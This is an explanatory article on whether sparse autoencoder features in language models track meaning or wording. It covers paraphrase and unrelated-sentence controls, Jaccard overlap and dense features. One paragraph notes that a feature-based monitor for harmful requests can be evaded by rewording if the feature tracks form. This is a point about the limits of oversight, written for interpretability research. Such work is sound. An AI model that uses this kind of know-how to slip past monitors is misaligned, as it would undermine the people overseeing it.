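# Do learned features track meaning or surface form? Paraphrase and unrelated-sentence controls in interpretability research

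## What would it mean for a feature to track meaning?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, convert text into long lists of numbers, transform those numbers many times, and convert the result back into text. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers in the middle represent. One widely used approach breaks them into *features*, components that are active for some texts and inactive for most. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge, bugs in computer code and deception. But a feature that is active for texts about deception might be responding to deception, or to the word "lie" and a few words that often appear near it. Someone reading the texts that activate it most could easily mistake one for the other.

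A common way to test whether features track meaning or surface form is to count how many features a sentence shares with a paraphrase of it and how many it shares with an unrelated sentence. Interpreting these counts is harder than computing them, and depends on the criterion for calling a feature "on".

### From text to features

A language model first splits text into *tokens*, which are short strings such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers) that passes through a stack of *layers*. Each layer adjusts the vector at every token position, partly by using information from earlier tokens. The model's internal activity at a given layer and token is therefore a single vector. In Qwen3.5-9B, the open model that Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used in *Beyond Token Scale*, this vector contains 4,096 numbers. Because the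 layers draw on earlier tokens, the vector at the end of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence.

The individual numbers in a model's internal activity are hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a single unit in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has numbers, so each concept gets a direction, which is a pattern across many numbers. Here, a feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that a tool has learned to pick out.

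That tool is usually a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activity of the first. Its encoder takes a vector x and assigns every feature a number, the feature's activation. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the vector by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its activation:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and b is a constant offset. Training rewards close reconstruction and penalizes feature activity, so the SAE learns to use few active features. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a given token. Its reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. The features may therefore have missed up to 35% of the variance, which no feature-based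 test can measure.

The encoder's raw score for a feature is rarely exactly zero, so the SAE needs a rule for when a feature counts as off. Early SAEs set negative scores to zero and kept every positive one. Many newer ones, including those in the public collection *Gemma Scope* (2024), use JumpReLU, a rule from *Jumping Ahead* (2024) that gives each feature its own threshold, learned in training. Scores above the threshold stay unchanged, and scores below it become zero.

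Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured these thresholds for Google's Gemma-3-27B. At layer 31 of 62, the SAE had 16,384 features, of which an average of 22.4 were active at the end of a text. The thresholds ranged from about 201 to about 5,198. The median active feature scored 1.67 times its threshold, but 11.6% of active features were within 10% of their thresholds, and a slight change to the text could plausibly switch those off. Some SAEs instead keep only the highest scores in a batch of inputs. Those that Wang and colleagues trained keep an average of 128 per input, so a feature can be switched off because others scored higher. Under either rule, a feature that is "off" may still be weakly present in the vector.

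### Comparing two texts

A text's *active set* is the set of features that are active for it at a given layer and token position. Researchers usually compare two texts by the *Jaccard overlap* (intersection over union) of their active sets, which is the number of features active for both texts divided by the number active for at least one.

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one sentence activates features 8, 17, 42, 88 and 105, and another activates features 8, 42, 88, 230 and 611. They share three features (8, 42 and 88) and activate seven between them, so their Jaccard overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43. This is lower than the 60% of each sentence's features that are shared, because the Jaccard formula counts the unshared features of both sentences. If the sentences shared four of their five features, the overlap would be 4/6, or about 0.67, and if they shared two, it would be 2/8, or 0.25.

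The measure ignores how strongly a feature fires. Its maximum is also lower when the sets differ in size. For example, a set of five inside a set of twenty scores only 5/20.

Each token in a sentence has its own active set, so researchers have to reduce many sets to one. *Last-token reading* uses only the active set at the final token, on the assumption that the model has gathered the sentence's content there. Averaging takes each feature's mean activation over all the tokens. Taking the maximum records each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, so a single token is enough to bring a feature into the set. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used the maximum in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* because it keeps the most salient activation and depends less on the length of the text.

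These methods can give different results for the same feature. For example, a feature with a threshold of 3 might score 1, 0, 6 and 1 on the four tokens of a short sentence. It is off if we read only the last token, which scores 1, and on if we take the maximum, which is 6. With averaging, the result depends on the order of the steps. If the SAE processes each token separately, the activations become 0, 0, 6 and 0, and their mean is 1.5, which is above zero, so the feature is on. If the researcher averages the model's vectors first and runs the SAE once on the result, the feature scores 2, which is below the threshold, so it is off. Wang and colleagues used the first order for ordinary SAEs and the second for SAEs that they had trained on averages of longer passages.

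### Content or form

The *content hypothesis* is that a feature fires for a certain subject, claim or concept, however the text expresses it. The rival *form hypothesis* is that the feature fires for certain words, characters or formats, and appears to track a concept only because writers usually express the concept that way.

Researchers have known for some time of features that clearly track meaning and others that clearly track surface form. Templeton and colleagues ran the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge through Claude 3 Sonnet in several languages. In every example they showed, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature, which English vocabulary cannot explain. For surface form, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active.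 One of their SAEs also had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the token "the" in different contexts.

Most of the dispute is about features that fall between these. Wang and colleagues give an example using backtracking, where a reasoner drops one plan and tries another. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word but involves no backtracking. A feature for backtracking should fire only on the first sentence, and a feature for the word "wait" only on the second.

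Ma and colleagues turned this idea into explicit conditions for a "genuine reasoning feature". It should fire reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text. It should not fire on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore". And it should remain stable when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary and style but keeps the logic. Applied to any other kind of content, the same conditions are a fair definition of what it would mean for a feature to track meaning.

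These conditions are strict, and there is some reason to expect many features to fail them. In a simplified model, Ma and colleagues treat the activity on reasoning text as the sum of two parts: a stable cue, such as the word "wait", which always points in the same direction, and everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, which spreads thinly over many directions. An SAE is trained with a penalty on activity. It can capture the cue with one feature, but capturing the varying part would take many weak activations, each reducing the reconstruction error by barely more than it adds to the penalty. For a fixed penalty, the amount of the varying part that the SAE retains falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. The proof covers an idealized SAE, and Ma and colleagues offer it as motivation for their experiments rather than as an account of real training.

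The experiments support this. In each of 22 settings, the researchers took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text, then inserted a few tokens associated with those features into text with no reasoning in it. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded, depending on the setting.

Wang and colleagues examined a random sample of 1,000 features from an ordinary SAE. They counted a feature as high-level if at least six of ten strongly activating passages shared a stable concept and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, would explain the activations as well. Only 17.2% passed. The rest can't all be called form features, since a feature with no clear pattern also fails, but evidently one can't assume that a randomly chosen SAE feature represents a concept.

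### Why the strongest examples cannot settle it

The natural way to find out what a feature responds to is to read the texts that activate it most. Automated tools do much the same when they write a feature's label, a short description of what it supposedly detects. But texts on one subject also share vocabulary. If a feature's top ten texts are all obituaries, they may well all contain phrases like "survived by". The feature could then be tracking either the subject or the phrase, and reading ten more obituaries would not show which.

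Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem with BERT, an early language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. In a collection of Quora questions, the sentences that most activated one neuron were questions about what particular songs meant. The neuron might respond to song titles or, as the researchers noted, to questions with that specific structure. When they tested the same neuron on Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event. When they tested it on sentences from novels, the top ones fit neither pattern.

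Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for randomly chosen directions, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for sentences drawn at random. A list of top examples can therefore look coherent without a single concept behind it. This illusion may be weaker for SAE features, which are generally easier to interpret than neurons.

Top examples also can't show how many similar texts failed to activate the feature, because the list includes only texts that did. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) addresses this limitation.

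### The logic of the paraphrase test

Top examples don't separate content from form, so the paraphrase test creates a case that does. For the sentence "The ferry was late because of fog," a paraphrase might be "Thick mist delayed the boat," which keeps the meaning but changes every important word. An unrelated sentence might be "Her grandfather collected Roman coins." Karne (2026) used triplets like this in *One Language, Two Scripts* to ask whether SAE features represent abstract meaning or depend on how the text is written.

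If features track content, the ferry sentence should share many more features with the mist sentence than with the coin sentence. If they track words, it should share about equally few with both, because it has no important word in common with either.

The evidence is the difference between the two overlaps:

difference = J(original, paraphrase) − J(original, unrelated)

An overlap of 0.5 between a sentence and its paraphrase means little without a baseline. All three sentences are short English statements that end with a full stop, and some features will be active on almost any such sentence. When features are read at the last token, the active set may come from the full stop itself. The unrelated pair shows how much overlap arises without shared meaning, though how large this baseline should be is a separate question. If the unrelated pair also scored 0.5, the test would provide no evidence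 that the features track meaning. If it scored 0.2, shared meaning would be the leading explanation for the remaining 0.3.

Meaning would not be the only possible explanation for the difference, because the subtraction includes everything that the paraphrase keeps and the unrelated sentence loses. Real paraphrases tend to reword less thoroughly than the one about the mist, and often keep names, numbers and technical terms. They also stay on the same topic, which sentences can do without making the same claim.

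The result also describes a whole set of features at once. Suppose two active sets of 22 features have 15 in common, giving an overlap of 15/29, or about 0.52. This could mean that 15 features do not depend on wording and the other 7 in each set do, in which case each hypothesis would be right about some of the features in the same sentence. We cannot tell from the overlap alone which features depend on wording, or whether the same 15 would remain active under a different paraphrase.

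### What depends on the answer

Suppose a company monitors one feature to catch harmful requests. If the feature tracks content, the monitor works however a user phrases the request. If it tracks form, a user can evade the monitor by choosing different words, perhaps unintentionally, and harmless text that contains the usual words will set it off. The Karne study of feature labels describes the same danger for a feature labelled "deception", which might detect deception mainly in English and less well in other languages, without an auditor being able to tell this from the label. Patchy features also limit research on the model. Tian and colleagues point out that we can learn how a model handles harmful requests in general from a feature that fires on all of them, but a feature that fires on only some tells us only about the inputs that happen to activate it.

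Tian and colleagues tested how patchy features are in practice by having a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a given feature, then measuring how often the feature fired on them. Most features in their main sample, from an SAE for the small model Gemma 2 2B, did well. But of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. Poor imitations do not seem to explain these failures. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it.

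## How is a paraphrase test built, and what does a simple one find?

Karne ran two paraphrase tests in 2026. *One Language, Two Scripts*, from March, used only 30 original sentences, and its tables are short enough to check figure by figure. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, from June, used 300 sentences and prepared them far more carefully, so it is the better guide to building a test.

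### Choosing the sentences

For the June study, Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a public collection of professionally translated text. About 100 each came from Wikinews, the Wikijunior children's books and the Wikivoyage travel guide. This mixture makes the result less likely to depend on one style of writing.

FLORES+ includes translations of each sentence into Russian and Serbian, both in the Cyrillic alphabet. Serbian speakers also use the Latin alphabet, and a fixed table of letters converts either script into the other without loss, so Karne could produce a Latin version of every Serbian sentence automatically. The 300 original sentences, their paraphrases and their unrelated partners each appear in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin, for a total of 300 × 3 × 4 = 3,600 texts.

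### Writing the paraphrases

Changing more words in a paraphrase separates meaning from wording more clearly, but it also makes an accidental change of meaning more likely. Karne had Claude Opus 4.6 write the English paraphrases, and most of the instructions are meant to prevent such changes. "Sometimes" must not become "often", an "outbreak" must not become an "epidemic", and a hedged claim must stay hedged. Names, numbers and technical terms must stay exactly the same. The model should also use different vocabulary and sentence structure "where natural" and keep each paraphrase within 30% of the original's length.

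A paraphrase can follow these rules and still keep many of the original words. For example, the set includes the sentence "Suspected cases of H5N1 in Croatia and Denmark remain unconfirmed," which could be paraphrased as "Possible H5N1 infections in Croatia and Denmark still lack confirmation." The two sentences share five of their ten words, including the names of the virus and both countries, so a feature for the word "Denmark" could easily be active for both.

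Claude translated the English paraphrase into Russian and Serbian. A professional translator produced the Russian original, so the two Russian texts can differ in translation habits as well as in the intended rewording. This may lower their overlap a little.

### Choosing the unrelated partners

Each unrelated partner in the June study is another FLORES+ sentence in the same language and script, within three words of the target's length. Without this length limit, the partners might be much shorter than the paraphrases, and an effect of length could be mistaken for an effect of meaning.

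Two sentences can match in all these respects and still have quite different grammar. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, showed how much this can matter. They compared about 2,000 sentences with several kinds of partner sentence in DeepSeek-V3. Their method uses whole activity vectors instead of SAE features, and checks whether sentences that are close neighbors have partners that are also close neighbors. A score of 0 means the two sets of vectors are independent, and 1 means the nearest neighbors always coincide.

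Randomly chosen partners scored 0 at every layer. The researchers also built "syntax twins", which have the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings. For example, "A clever fox hid behind a bush" is the twin of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn". These pairs scored above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers joined the vectors of the last six tokens end to end, and above 0.4 when they averaged them. These scores don't apply to Jaccard overlap, a different measure, but a test that used twins instead of random partners would have a much higher baseline for the overlap expected without shared meaning. A test with random partners therefore can't rule out shared grammar as a reason why paraphrases overlap more.

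### Checking the pairs

Karne first checked the paraphrases automatically with LaBSE, a model that converts a sentence in any of 109 languages into a vector. Its developers trained it to give sentences with the same meaning similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Karne required a score of at least 0.80. Of the 300 English paraphrases, 203 passed on the first attempt, and Claude rewrote the other 97 at least once. The final set averaged 0.937.

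Two native speakers of each language then checked the pairs. They answered yes or no to whether each paraphrase kept the meaning and whether it read naturally. The instructions illustrated these questions with the sentence "The committee voted to approve the budget on Tuesday." A version in which the committee votes to *reject* the budget fails only on meaning, and "On Tuesday, committee voted approval to budget" fails only on naturalness. When a paraphrase failed on either count, the validator corrected it, usually by changing one to three words.

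The validators accepted 96.0% of the English paraphrases without changes, 90.7% of the Russian ones and 70.7% of the Serbian ones. All the paraphrases they corrected had already passed the LaBSE filter. They found errors of meaning, not just awkward wording, in 11 English paraphrases, 10 Russian and 74 Serbian, out of 300 in each language. The Serbian figure is the least certain, because the two validators agreed on whether to accept or correct only 77 of the 100 Serbian pairs they both judged, compared with 89 for Russian and 100 for English. Karne attributes the Serbian disagreements mainly to borderline cases where a small fix was optional. Even so, the filter alone would have left many faulty Serbian pairs in the test. These seem to have had little effect on the main results, since Karne found no robust difference there between corrected and accepted paraphrases.

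### Does the filter select easy paraphrases?

A filter can also remove good paraphrases. If LaBSE gives higher scores to sentences that share words, a cutoff will tend to remove the most thorough rewordings, which best separate meaning from form. The surviving paraphrases would then share more features with their originals partly because they share more words. The difference between paraphrase overlap and unrelated overlap would grow without the features tracking meaning any better.

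Direct evidence shows that LaBSE cutoffs reject genuine paraphrases, although it is old and comes from languages other than English. *Few-shot Controllable Style Transfer for Low-Resource Multilingual Settings* (2021) compared LaBSE scores with human judgments in Hindi, Bengali, Kannada and Telugu. Among pairs that most annotators judged the same or only slightly different in meaning, 84% of Hindi pairs scored above 0.75 and 75% above 0.85. For Telugu, the figures were 63% and 46%. A cutoff of 0.80 would therefore have rejected 16% to 25% of the acceptable Hindi pairs and 37% to 54% of the Telugu ones. LaBSE probably does better in English, so these rates are not estimates for Karne's English sentences.

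Similarity models also tend to favor shared words. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, gave models a sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor that kept most of the sentence's words but changed its meaning. A model passed if it placed the sentence and its paraphrase closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Two recent embedding models trained to measure similarity of meaning were nearly perfect when the distractor changed a name or other entity. They did much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as a color, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

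*PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) compared three language models as paraphrasers, using another language model to judge whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning. It also measured edit distance, here the number of word changes needed to turn one sentence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sentence.

| Paraphrasing model | Similarity of meaning (0–5) | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
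| gpt-oss-20b | 4.44 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.39 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4.26 | 0.81 |

The model with the highest similarity score changed the originals the least, so Frank and Afli did not choose on similarity alone. They picked Gemma because its paraphrases differed much more from the originals and scored only slightly lower on judged similarity, and because it ran faster. Karne's filter did not require a minimum amount of rewording. The 2021 style-transfer study did discard pairs with similarity scores above 0.98, to remove exact copies.

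The filter probably favors easier paraphrases, but the published pass rates aren't enough to tell by how much. Of the 97 English sentences that needed another attempt, some may have started with bad paraphrases, and others with good ones that LaBSE rejected for changing too many words. Native speakers could settle this by judging the rejected versions. Comparing the word overlap of rejected and accepted versions would also help.

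A better filter might process both sentences together. In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) tested similarity models on sentence pairs that shared most of their words, with equal word overlap for paraphrases and non-paraphrases. The measure was AUC, the probability that a random paraphrase pair scores higher than a random non-paraphrase pair. Guessing gives 0.5. Most models that convert each sentence to a vector separately scored between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best reached 0.70. Deng did not name LaBSE among the models, but it also converts each sentence separately.

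Deng then put both sentences into one prompt and trained a simple classifier on the language model's internal activity at the last token. The classifier scored 0.90 to 0.96 with Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. When Deng swapped the second sentence for one from another pair, the score fell to about 0.5, so the classifier was using the relation between the sentences. However, some ready-made models that also process both sentences together scored below 0.65, so processing them together does not guarantee a high score.

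### A simple test with thirty triplets

The 30 triplets in Karne's March study contain 90 English sentences of 7 to 13 words each. Karne translated them into Serbian Cyrillic with Google Translate, then automatically converted them to Serbian Latin, for a total of 270 sentences. Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed the translations for accuracy and natural phrasing, and LaBSE scores confirmed that the paraphrases were much closer to the originals than the unrelated sentences.

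Serbian is useful here because it can be written in either Latin or Cyrillic script. Switching scripts keeps the words and their meaning the same, but the model's tokenizer splits the two versions into entirely different tokens, except for shared punctuation such as the full stop.

Karne ran every sentence through five models in Google's Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At three or four layers in each model, an SAE with 65,536 features converted the final token's vector into an active set, which Karne defined as the features with an activation above 0.1. That cutoff probably removed very little, since the built-in thresholds Karne later measured were far higher.

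Averaged over all models and layers, the Jaccard overlap was about 0.54 between an original and its paraphrase and about 0.28 between an original and an unrelated sentence. The paraphrase average was higher at every layer of every model, in English and in both Serbian scripts.

If two active sets are the same size, a Jaccard overlap of J means that each shares a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of its features with the other. A sentence therefore shares about 70% of its active features with its paraphrase (an overlap of 0.54) and about 44% with an unrelated sentence (an overlap of 0.28). Since an unrelated sentence shares most of what a paraphrase does, only the remaining 26 percentage points can be evidence that features track meaning.

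### How model size changes the result

The averages combine models that behave quite differently. This table gives Karne's figures for English and Serbian Latin, plus the difference between paraphrase overlap and unrelated-sentence overlap.

| Comparison | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, paraphrase | 0.629 | 0.546 | 0.498 | 0.513 | 0.477 |
| English, unrelated | 0.351 | 0.251 | 0.221 | 0.221 | 0.193 |
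| English, difference | 0.278 | 0.295 | 0.277 | 0.292 | 0.284 |
| Serbian Latin, paraphrase | 0.595 | 0.555 | 0.526 | 0.526 | 0.496 |
| Serbian Latin, unrelated | 0.493 | 0.341 | 0.262 | 0.235 | 0.210 |
| Serbian Latin, difference | 0.102 | 0.214 | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.286 |

In Serbian Latin, the difference almost triples between the smallest model and the largest. Larger models separate the two kinds of pair better because overlap falls much more between unrelated sentences (by about 0.28) than between paraphrases (by about 0.10). Serbian Cyrillic follows a similar pattern, with the difference growing from 0.165 to 0.292.

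Paraphrase overlap alone would wrongly suggest that the smallest model has the more meaning-based features, because its overlap is higher, 0.595 against 0.496. Two unrelated Serbian sentences in that model already overlap by 0.493, so each shares about two-thirds of its active features with the other. Many of those shared features may respond to little more than the text being in Serbian.

In English, the difference between the two overlaps stays close to 0.28 across model sizes, even though both overlaps fall by about 0.15. A plausible explanation is that even the smallest model has learned enough English to distinguish these short sentences, while its Serbian is much weaker.

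Karne suggests that paraphrase overlap falls in larger models because their features are finer-grained and respond to small differences between paraphrases that smaller models miss. The experiment does not test this explanation. Each model also has its own SAE, so the trend may partly come from differences in how finely the SAEs divide up the models' activity.

### Does changing the script matter less than rewording?

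The March study reports that changing a sentence's script disturbs its features less than paraphrasing it does. On average, the same sentence in the two Serbian scripts had a feature overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.54 for a sentence and its paraphrase in the same script. The results for individual models are less consistent.

| Comparison | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.501 | 0.537 | 0.571 | 0.624 | 0.649 |
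| Paraphrase, both in Latin | 0.595 | 0.555 | 0.526 | 0.526 | 0.496 |
| Paraphrase, both in Cyrillic | 0.634 | 0.537 | 0.520 | 0.516 | 0.510 |
| Unrelated, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.421 | 0.324 | 0.253 | 0.233 | 0.211 |

At 270 million parameters, a change of script disturbs the features more than a paraphrase does, so the claim is false. At 1 billion, the two disturb the features about equally. From 4 billion upward, the claim holds because a paraphrase disturbs the features more, by about 0.05 at 4 billion and about 0.15 in the largest model.

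The trend across scripts is stronger evidence than the trend for paraphrases, because as models get larger, overlap between sentences with the same meaning rises while overlap between unrelated sentences falls. A sentence overlaps with its own transliteration more than with an unrelated sentence in the other script, by 0.08 in the smallest model and 0.44 in the largest. Token count doesn't explain the pattern, since the two versions of a sentence differed by only one or two tokens on average and this difference had almost no correlation with overlap (r = 0.055).

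Karne also tested whether the models had memorized texts that appear online in both scripts. The test compared an original in one script with a paraphrase in the other, a combination that training data would rarely contain. The overlap averaged 0.47 and stayed between about 0.46 and 0.50 at every model size, while the floor for unrelated sentences across scripts fell by half as the models grew. Memorization is therefore an unlikely explanation for the overlap, at least in the larger models. In the smallest model, the overlap was only about 0.07 above the floor.

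The comparison between script and wording depends on how much the paraphrases change each sentence. Converting the script keeps every word in its place, while a paraphrase can replace one word or nearly all of them. Very light paraphrases could reverse the result even in the largest model. Results from these 30 paraphrases therefore don't establish a general ranking of script and wording.

Translation errors could also favor the claim. If Google Translate changed the meaning of a Serbian paraphrase, the overlap between original and paraphrase would fall, but the overlap across scripts would not, because both scripts would contain the same error. The June validators corrected 29% of the Serbian paraphrases that had passed the automatic checks. At that rate, about nine of these 30 would have needed correction, although these sentences are shorter and probably easier to translate. These errors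 don't seem to explain the whole result, since the English paraphrases, which needed no translation, had an even lower overlap in the largest model (0.477).

The result may not extend to languages that people normally write in only one script. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, found that text converted into the Latin alphabet activated almost entirely different units from text in the native script. Karne points out that such romanized text is rare in training data, so the conversion makes a sentence unusual as well as changing its script. Serbian Latin, by contrast, is in everyday use. If this explanation is right, features carry over between scripts when the model has been trained on plenty of text in both.

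### How far thirty triplets can go

Karne reports averages for the 30 triplets without confidence intervals, so we can only estimate their precision roughly. If the overlaps of individual pairs had a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 30 would have a standard error of about 0.02. The difference of 0.28 between paraphrases and unrelated sentences would then be far too large to be chance, but the lead of 0.05 for script over wording at 4 billion parameters would be much less certain. Karne also ranks original sentences above paraphrases for overlap across scripts, but the averages, 0.58 and 0.59, are too close to support a ranking in either direction.

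All five models come from one family, and Karne used one SAE width, one sparsity setting and a few layers in each model. The study measures only which features are active. Testing whether the model uses the shared features when it processes a sentence would require changing them and observing the effect, which Karne leaves to future work.

The June study addresses sample size and translation quality by using 300 sentences that native speakers had checked. Karne again found that switching scripts changed the features of Gemma-3-27B less than rewording did. The average overlap was 0.73 after a switch of script and 0.63 after rewording, though the script switch was in Serbian and the rewordings were in English.

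## How much overlap should unrelated sentences show?

In the June study, Karne also made a harder comparison than rewording a sentence in English, pairing an English sentence with a Russian paraphrase that shared its meaning but not its language, script or wording. The active sets for these pairs in Gemma-3-27B had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.39. The average fell to 0.13 when an unrelated Russian sentence replaced the paraphrase.

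This second figure is a *floor*, the overlap to expect when the property under test (here, shared meaning) is absent. It is about 190 times the overlap predicted by the simplest calculation of chance.

### If every feature were equally likely

Suppose an SAE has m features, and each text activates k of them at random, with every feature equally likely. Any feature that is active for the first text then has a probability of k/m of being active for the second. The first text has k active features, so the expected number of shared features is

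k × k/m = k²/m

Karne's SAE at layer 31 has 16,384 features, of which an average of 22.4 are active. The formula therefore gives 22.4²/16,384, or about 0.03, shared features per pair of texts, which is roughly one shared feature in every 33 pairs. The two texts in a pair together activate almost 44.8 different features, so the expected Jaccard overlap is about 0.03/44.8, or 0.0007.

Multiplying the shared fraction, 2J/(1 + J), by 22.4 converts the measured overlaps into numbers of features.

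| Comparison | Jaccard overlap | Shared features, out of 22.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets, all features equally likely | 0.0007 | 0.03 |
| English sentence, unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5.2 |
| English sentence, Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12.6 |
| English sentence, English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17.3 |

Unrelated sentences therefore share about five features, and an English sentence shares twelve or thirteen with its Russian paraphrase. Shared meaning could explain the difference of about seven. These counts are approximate because the set size of 22.4 comes from one layer and the overlaps are averages over all 62.

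### Why common features raise the floor

The first calculation goes wrong because some features fire far more often than others. Let pᵢ be the fraction of texts that activate feature i. If we choose two texts independently, the probability that both activate feature i is pᵢ². Adding this up over all the features gives

expected number of shared features = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

The rates themselves add up to k, the average number of active features. If they are all equal, each is k/m and the sum of squares is k²/m, as before. Otherwise the sum is larger:

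p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + … = k²/m + m × (variance of the rates)

Equal rates therefore give the lowest possible floor. The formula holds even if some features tend to fire together, because an expected total is always the sum of the separate expectations. When the two texts are in different languages, pᵢ² becomes pᵢ × qᵢ, where qᵢ is the feature's rate in the second language.

Five features that are active on every text are enough to produce Karne's floor. They contribute 5 to the sum, and the other 17.4 active features, spread evenly over the rest of the SAE, add about 0.02. The overlap is then 5.02/39.78, or about 0.13. Twenty features that are each active on half of all texts would give the same result, since 20 × 0.5² is also 5.

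Moderately common features can't produce an overlap of 5 between unrelated sentences. A feature that is active on 10% of texts adds only 0.01 to the expected overlap, so reaching 5 would take 500 such features. Those 500 would put an average of 50 features in each active set, more than twice its actual size.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial dataset that has the same limit. It imitates the uneven rates of real features by giving 3,200 features rates between about 0.0003% and 6.3%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with about 20 active at once. The formula gives 0.64 shared features, about five times as many as with equal rates, but the Jaccard overlap is still only 0.016. A floor of 0.13 would require features that fire on a much larger share of texts.

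If unrelated sentences share 5.2 of 22.4 active features, a feature active for one sentence has a 23% chance of being active for the other. Karne provides a partial check on this estimate, using features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content. These features also fired on unrelated English sentences 22% of the time at layer 16, 19% at layer 31 and 5.5% at layer 53.

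So even features that seem to track content in two languages can be quite common. The layer 16 figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 8% to 32%. Karne calculated the interval by resampling whole features, so its width suggests that a few very common features strongly affect the average. The test excluded features whose labels described surface form. If those features tend to be more common, excluding them would help explain why the deepest layer falls so far below 23%.

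### What the common features respond to

Researchers often call a feature *dense* if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), an early SAE paper, reported that the same dense features kept appearing in different SAEs for the language model GPT-2 small. The two densest fired on about 40% and 35% of tokens. One was more active later in the text, and the other near the beginning.

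Most features fire much less often. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compared three kinds of SAE and found median firing rates between 0.24% and 1.10%. Expected overlap depends on the square of each feature's firing rate, so a feature with a rate of 40% contributes about 28,000 times as much as one with a rate of 0.24%.

Better SAE training is unlikely to remove the dense features that add to the overlap between unrelated sentences, because these features seem to reflect something in the model itself. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense features are just a fault in SAE training, using layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed all the directions covered by an SAE's dense features from the model's activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions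 of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared as usual. Training for longer didn't reduce the number of dense features.

Sun and colleagues also identified what many of these features track. Some follow a token's position in its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text. Others respond to parts of speech, help set how confident the model is about the next token, or make next tokens that begin with a certain letter more likely. Two sentences can share all of these features without sharing a topic. Karne matched sentence lengths, which probably makes position features more likely to overlap.

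Another group of dense features seems to represent different content in different texts. In one text, a pair of features at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, while in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activity toward one feature or the other as it continued a text, and a language model judged which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the judge found the answer unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

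If these features represent different things in different texts, two unrelated sentences can activate the same feature for different reasons, and the Jaccard formula still counts it as shared. Sun and colleagues do not consider it proven that the features change in this way, because they could instead represent some general property that is hard to describe.

Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so one is active when the other is off. Suppose every text activates exactly one feature of a pair, with equal probability. Two unrelated texts will then activate the same feature half the time, which adds 0.5 to the expected number of shared features. Ten such pairs would be enough for unrelated texts to share five features on average.

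These published rates cover all tokens, but the overlap in a last-token test depends on how often features fire at the ends of sentences. A feature for full stops is active on only a small share of all tokens, so it may not count as dense. But if the test reads each sentence at its final full stop, the feature will be active almost every time and add nearly 1 to the expected overlap.

### Measuring the floor

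Researchers can measure a floor without knowing how often each feature fires, because the average overlap between randomly paired sentences already includes the effect of every common feature. To find how much of the floor comes from firing rates alone, they can shuffle the data. For each feature, they keep the number of sentences that activate it but choose those sentences at random. If the real unrelated pairs overlap more than the shuffled ones, the paired sentences must share something else, such as a similar length or style.

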